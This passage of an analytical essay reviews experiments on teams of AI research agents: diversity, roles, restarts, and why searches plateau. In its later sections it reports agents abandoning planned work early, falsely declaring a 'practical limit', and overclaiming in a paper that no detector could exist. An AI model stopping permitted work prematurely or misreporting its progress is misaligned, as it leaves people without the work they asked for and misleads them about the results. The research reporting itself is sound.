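| Identical | 16 | 16 | 65.5% |
| Different personas | 8 | 12 | 66.0% |
| Different models | 4 | 4 | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 2 | 76.9% |

A persona is an instruction such as "You are a careful logician". Personas raised the best accuracy by half a point when all the agents used the same model, but by more than five points when the models differed as well.

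Yang, Qu and colleagues explain the plateau by counting independent sources of evidence instead of agents. Suppose a team has $K$ such sources and each uncovers a fraction $\alpha$ of whatever evidence is still missing. The share of the evidence that the team recovers is then

$$1-(1-\alpha)^K$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5, one source recovers 50%, two independent sources recover 75% and four recover 94%. Sixteen agents that reason the same way may be equivalent to little more than one source. On a set of science questions, the similarity of the agents' written reasoning implied that teams of identical agents were equivalent to about 1.2 independent sources, and teams with different models and personas to about 1.5.

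This is good evidence that copies make related mistakes, but weak evidence about research. The models all had only seven or eight billion parameters, and the results for single-model teams are averages over three models, so they don't show how a mixed team compares with copies of the best one. Every agent also answered the same question, so they couldn't divide the work. A company whose own model is much better than the alternatives might lose more in ability than it gained in variety by mixing in weaker models.

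### Sharing findings and dividing roles

Agents that share their findings can avoid repeating one another's failures, but they can also all copy the same early success. *AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested both effects on a practical problem in AI research, making programs run faster on AI chips. Teams of four agents worked independently, shared their findings, or shared their findings while taking specialised roles. A role consisted of instructions about which ideas to pursue, plus relevant knowledge and procedures. The table gives the running time of each team's final program in milliseconds, so lower is better.

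| Model and task | Independent | Shared findings | Shared findings and roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, task 1 | 5.20 | 4.73 | 4.67 |
| GPT-6 Astra, task 2 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.251 |
| GPT-6 Astra, task 3 | 8.82 | 7.38 | 6.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra, task 4 | 0.482 | 0.479 | 0.473 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, task 1 | 11.9 | 15.6 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, task 2 | 0.523 | 0.593 | 0.392 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, task 4 | 1.77 | 1.58 | 1.41 |

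(On task 3, no team of Luna agents produced a correct program.)

Sharing alone helped in five of the seven comparisons and hurt in two, where it made the final program 31% and 13% slower. Teams with roles produced the fastest program in all seven, with running times 2% to 28% lower than independent agents' programs. If the three arrangements were equally good and the comparisons independent, an arrangement chosen in advance would have about a 1 in 2,200 chance of winning all seven.

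Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although Zhou and colleagues did not repeat any runs and some of the differences are tiny. They also did not measure how varied the agents' ideas were, so roles may have helped in another way, such as by giving agents useful knowledge. Nor did they test roles without sharing, so it isn't clear that a team needs both.

Their system also limits what agents share. A leader agent may pass an unsolved difficulty to only one other agent, which keeps the whole team from pursuing the same doubtful explanation. It can share well-supported findings more widely, along with the conditions under which they were tested.

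Roles gave good results in Zhou and colleagues' teams, while expert groups produced narrow proposals, likely because the agents had different tasks. The experts had to agree on one proposal, so their different views could disappear in the discussion. In Zhou and colleagues' teams, every agent developed its own complete solution and could reject advice that did not suit it. Agents are more likely to stay different if each has its own work to finish.

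### Sixteen agents and one bug

Agents can also repeat one another's work because only one task is available. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. They produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. The compiler could compile version 6.9 of the Linux operating system's core for three types of processor.

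Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, let each agent choose its own work instead of using a leader agent to assign it, and the agents usually took the "next most obvious" problem (InfoQ, 2026). This caused serious trouble when they tried to compile Linux, because several would hit the same bug at once, write different fixes and overwrite one another's work. Sixteen agents stuck on one bug progress about as fast as one agent, or more slowly if they undo each other's fixes.

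Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler he could trust. He had each agent compile most of the Linux files with GCC and only a random selection with Claude's compiler. If Linux then failed to work, the fault had to be in the files that agent had compiled with Claude's compiler. Because the selections differed, the agents found different bugs and could fix them at the same time. He also gave agents separate projects when they were likely to run into the same bug, and had some of them specialise.

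There had been plenty of bugs all along, but whichever one stopped Linux from working hid the rest. Using GCC exposed more of them, so the same 16 agents had more useful work to choose from without needing more varied ideas. A company could do something similar wherever it can replace most of a system with parts it trusts and test the remainder. This is harder in research on an open question, because there is rarely a finished answer to borrow parts from.

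### From nine agents to a thousand

Data on human scientists cover far more researchers, but are only indirect evidence about copies of an AI agent. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined about 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published more papers and received more citations than those who didn't, but together they covered a nearly 5% narrower range of topics. People chose those topics, and many of them used AI to analyse data rather than to propose ideas. They may have chosen topics with plentiful data. Two scientists can also do different work on the same topic, so a narrower range of topics need not mean more duplication.

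The experiments with agents are more direct, but their teams had only 2 to 16 members, far fewer than the workforces in forecasts of automated research. Most teams worked on tasks that could be scored quickly or had a clear test, and nobody carried out the thousands of research proposals to see which were good.

Assigning directions would be harder with a thousand copies. Nine vague suggestions can send nine agents to nine of the eleven families in the April experiment. A thousand agents would average about 91 per family, so their directions would also have to separate them within each family. The company would probably need AI to write that many directions. When Claude wrote a large pool of ideas for the April experiment, the pool had the same bias towards self-training as the undirected agents. On an open question with no score, the agents would also find it harder to notice that the approach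 they all favoured was wrong.

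## Whether a plateau means an exhausted problem or a stuck searcher

When a team of agents reaches a plateau, its owner has to decide whether the problem is worth more money. The score is equally flat whether the agents have found nearly everything there is to find or have stopped looking widely. In the first case, adding more copies of the agents won't help. In the second, the problem is still a good one, and the owner should change how the agents search before giving up on it.

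### Different plateaus on one problem

An exhausted problem should stop every searcher at about the same level. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) reports eight runs of the same agent on problem 171 of Frontier-CS, a benchmark of open-ended programming problems. The runs levelled off at scores from 68.3 to 100.0, and a lot of extra computing power did not close the gaps. The run that stopped at 68.3 can't have exhausted the problem, because the same agent reached 100.0 in another run.

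Cai and colleagues also had a language model judge which solutions used similar approaches, and used its answers to map the solutions. Each run stayed mostly in one region of the map. The agents were refining ideas they had picked early on.

A plateau also suggests a stuck searcher when people already know a better solution. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five machine-learning papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method, and asked a GPT-5 agent to improve on the older methods that remained. Its gains levelled off after about nine hours. It then spent its time on retries, debugging and experiments much like those it had already run. Giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 did not help. The agent beat the older methods in only 1 of 15 runs, although in that run it also beat the paper's method.

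Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs on one task, which was to train a model on new categories without making it forget old ones. All of the runs used the same basic method under different names.

### Restarting from the best solution

An agent's own history may hold it back. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this by periodically deleting everything their agents had accumulated except the best solution so far. New agents then started from that solution with no record of earlier attempts.

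The experiment compared a single agent, four separate agents, and a team of four that could read one another's solutions and restarted three times. Each set-up used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and had the same budget of $40 for the chip program and $20 for each of the other tasks. The table gives the average and standard deviation over three runs.

| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Team with restarts |
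|---|---|---|---|
| AHC014, a rectangle puzzle (thousands of points, higher is better) | 795 ± 210 | 964 ± 57 | 1,103 ± 50 |
| Chip program (cycles, lower is better) | 1,426 ± 197 | 1,220 ± 44 | 1,097 ± 18 |
| Frontier-CS problem 171 (score, higher is better) | 64.0 ± 6.2 | 70.2 ± 1.1 | 80.8 ± 2.9 |
| Nanochat, training a small language model (error, lower is better) | 0.980 ± 0.003 | 0.980 ± 0.001 | 0.961 ± 0.012 |

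Four separate agents sharing one agent's budget did better than one agent on three tasks, and no better on nanochat. Splitting the money between four agents was therefore often better than letting one continue, though this doesn't show what three more agents would add with a larger budget. *AgentDiscover* (2026) reports a less favourable result on a scheduling task, where four agents found good solutions sooner than one but did not spend less on the model.

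The team with restarts did best on every task, but its agents also communicated, so the table doesn't show which feature helped. To separate the two, Tan and colleagues took searches that had already stalled on the rectangle puzzle and gave each agent 30 more proposals. Each agent either kept its history or started afresh from the best solution.

| Stalled search | Gain from continuing | Cost | Gain from restarting | Cost |
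|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% ± 0.2% | $6.66 | 4.5% ± 2.1% | $3.44 |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% ± 1.5% | $27.51 | 7.0% ± 3.3% | $13.97 |
| Four communicating agents | 1.4% ± 1.3% | $24.67 | 9.2% ± 6.9% | $15.32 |

For the communicating team, restarting brought about ten times as much improvement per dollar. It cost less because each further step costs more when the history is long. But with only three replicates and a wide spread, the gap between 1.4% and 9.2% is only about twice its standard error, and the test covers one puzzle. Restarts also did better for the single agent and the separate agents, which strengthens the case for them.

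The logs show that agents made smaller changes and reasoned less about each one as their histories grew, which may explain the difference. In the first ten proposals after the restart point, the typical edit was 40 lines for fresh agents and 6 for agents that continued. On the chip program, single agents produced nothing to test in 532 of 763 turns, and they ended nearly all of those turns by declaring a plateau. One agent wrote that it had "reached the practical limit" at 1,710 cycles but later got down to 1,644, and the best team with restarts reached 1,077.

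The agents had not always run out of ideas, either. One worked out a promising design in detail, corrected its own mistaken reason for rejecting it, and then declined to try it because it looked too complex and risky. In another run, after a restart, a fresh agent made a similarly large change to a program that took 1,201 cycles. The first version was slower, at 1,409 cycles, but the agent kept going, borrowed a trick from a teammate, and reached 1,136.

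This distinction affects estimates of how much another copy of an agent is worth. A company that added a fifth agent to a stalled team and gave it the team's full history might see almost no gain and conclude that the problem was exhausted.

### Why the gains shrink

Successive restarts produce smaller gains. On the rectangle puzzle, the average best score rose by 11.2% after the first restart, 4.8% after the second and 1.7% after the third. On the chip program, the gains were 7.0%, 2.6% and 1.6%. Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to solutions approaching an upper limit, which would mean the problems are being exhausted.

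That is plausible, but the searcher could still be part of the cause. New agents are copies of the same model, and they inherit the best solution, so they inherit its approach even without the reasoning behind it. On problem 171, Tan and colleagues' team averaged 80.8 after its third restart, which had added only 1.8%. Cai and colleagues averaged 92.8 on the problem with that number, using a different model, GPT-5.6-terra, and their own form of restart. If both groups scored the problem in the same way, Tan and colleagues' team still had plenty of room to improve.

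Cai and colleagues' method gives four new agents the old agent's files but not its conversation, runs each for a short time, and continues with the most successful. At equal cost, it averaged 0.78 across 13 tasks scored from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for a single uninterrupted run and 0.54 for the best of four shorter runs. In a separate comparison on 11 tasks, a single run scored 0.45. Clearing the conversation raised this to 0.55, branching into several agents raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71.

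These averages conceal large differences between tasks. The table shows average scores on five of them, each with its own scale.

| Task | One run | Best of four | Branching and clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache optimisation | 26.90 | 26.93 | 27.04 |
| Problem 171 | 84.3 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Finding the best ordering | 24.6 | 26.2 | 49.5 |
| Rectangle puzzle | 23.7 | 20.7 | 57.5 |
| Code-breaking | 155.3 | 141.1 | 144.6 |

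On the ordering task, agents that seemed to have levelled off in the mid-twenties were still far from the limit. The cache task looks exhausted, at least for this model, because the best run under every method scored exactly 27.05. On the code-breaking task, the uninterrupted run did better, so a company that restarted every slow search would sometimes lose useful progress.

### When the ideas are not the obstacle

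An agent may have the right idea but be unable to carry it out. Garikaparthi and colleagues tested this by telling the agent the central idea of each missing method. On the two tasks where it built a version of the idea, its results still fell short of the older methods. On another, it described the method correctly, but its program never generated the artificial training data that the method depends on, and it scored 71, compared with 4,101 in the original paper. The researchers conclude that execution was a bigger obstacle than ideas. The agent used GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, so a newer model might do much better.

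Narrow instructions can also stop a search. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent ran about a hundred experiments, one at a time, on the design of an image-recognition system. One early idea produced roughly 80% of the accuracy gain on a small benchmark, and progress later stalled for dozens of experiments. It resumed after people let the agent do more, including search the literature, without changing the underlying model. Safdar and Saadeldin changed several things at once in a single run, so it is unclear which change mattered.

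Software bugs can also cause a plateau. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analysed 10,469 experiments in which two AI models designed systems to detect collisions in dashcam videos. For much of the 27-day project, the software silently ignored the agents' changes to two settings. The best score jumped whenever people fixed a bug. More agents would only have run more experiments with the same bugs.

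Li then fitted a curve to the 3,003 experiments after the last fix, where $N$ is the number of experiments so far:

$$\text{best score} = a - bN^{-c}$$

Here $a$ is the ceiling the search approaches, $b$ sets the initial gap, and $c$ measures how quickly the gap closes. Li estimated $c$ at 0.11, so doubling the number of experiments closes only about 7% of the remaining gap. Halving the gap would take more than 500 times as many experiments. A fit to the whole project gave a $c$ of 0.34, but the bug fixes caused much of that progress.

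A low exponent does not show that the agents searched badly. When Li tried 172 randomly chosen designs, $c$ was 0.77, so doubling the experiments closed about 41% of the gap. But random search was approaching a lower ceiling (0.976, compared with 0.994 for the agents), and its best score after 50 experiments was 0.965, compared with 0.985 for the agents. Random draws from the agents' finished experiments gave an even higher exponent, 0.99, but that comparison is unfair because the agents had already picked out good designs.

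I would not rely on 0.11 as a general figure. It comes from one task, Li is affiliated with the tool that ran the experiments, and a curve of the best score so far can look smooth even when the experiments are in random order. Li also gives 0.9245 as the whole project's best score, which is hard to reconcile with the higher values in this analysis.

### Knowing when to search more widely

If a flat score can mean that the agent is searching too narrowly, the agent could change strategy when its score stops improving. Zou, Lam and colleagues tested this on 18 machine-learning tasks in *FML-bench* (2026). They first compared six search strategies using the same model, GPT-5.4, with 100 experiments per run. A simple greedy agent, which keeps a change only if it improves the score, averaged 0.192 on their measure of improvement. A much more elaborate agent that explores a branching tree of options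 averaged 0.193.

Of the six agents, the greedy one did best on tasks where many small changes helped and worst on tasks where few did. Zou and colleagues therefore built an agent that starts greedily and branches out from several earlier solutions once its score stops rising. It averaged 0.208, a small gain. This suggests that a plateau is a useful time to widen the search, although the researchers sorted the tasks into the two groups only after seeing the results.

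Across 324 runs, the number of distinct kinds of solution tried had essentially no correlation with the final result, which fits the mixed results from assigning agents different directions. Runs that moved further from the starting program did slightly better, as did those that explored fewer directions. A stuck agent may need to pursue one distant idea for a while instead of sampling many.

### Giving up too early on open questions

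When research has no score that can plateau, an agent has to judge for itself when an approach has failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper. The papers' original authors then graded the results.

One agent was asked how to control the personas that language models adopt. It planned to compare three methods over roughly 42 hours, but stopped after five, with some basic positive results from the first method and the other two untried. The other agent had to design a detector for changes in the data that a model receives. It rejected six approaches within 14 hours, tried no new one in the remaining 110, and argued in its paper that no such detector could exist. The human reviewer called this "a huge leap". A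 few quick failures on small or artificial datasets are weak evidence about whether a seventh approach would work.

Both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults while there was still time to fix them, but the agents mostly added caveats. They rarely used the option of handing the question to a fresh assistant that hadn't seen the failed attempts. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent made many of the same mistakes on the detector question, although it used up its budget in just over two days.

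Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Still, the agents' early commitments are visible in the logs and don't depend on the grades.

### A test for telling the causes apart

Researchers can test whether a plateau comes from the problem or the searcher by changing the searcher, keeping the problem the same, and seeing whether progress resumes. The test requires a saved copy of the stalled search and a comparison group that continues unchanged, as in Tan and colleagues' experiment, because even stalled agents sometimes improve a little. Both groups should get the same budget and several runs, since one lucky run could decide the result.

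It makes sense to start with the easiest changes, which are checking that the settings work and then clearing the history. Checking the settings could have saved Li's agents thousands of experiments. If these changes fail, the experimenter can try a different model, then better tools or a human expert.

If progress resumes when a new searcher takes over, the old searcher was at least part of the cause of the plateau. If it doesn't, the problem may be exhausted, or the new searcher may share the old one's limits. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an outside program kept an agent working after it would have stopped. The agent tried new combinations but kept the original solution. This is weak evidence that little was left to find, because the same agent did the searching. Repeated attempts by one model also failed on most of the selected Erdős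 problems, but about a dozen more had solutions within weeks. Only a proof that no better solution exists, or failure by many very different searchers, would justify much confidence that a problem is exhausted.

Restarting agents on a puzzle shows whether that puzzle has better solutions, but not whether the field has other puzzles as good. The test can't determine whether a whole field is running out of ideas, because the field's own results keep adding problems, so nobody can hold it fixed.

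Human fields already get something like a restart whenever a new generation arrives without its predecessors' failed attempts in mind, yet Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell over decades. Newcomers learn from the people they replace, so a field could stay stuck for a long time. Still, the fact that a fresh agent can easily revive a three-hour-old search is little reason to think the long decline can be reversed as easily.
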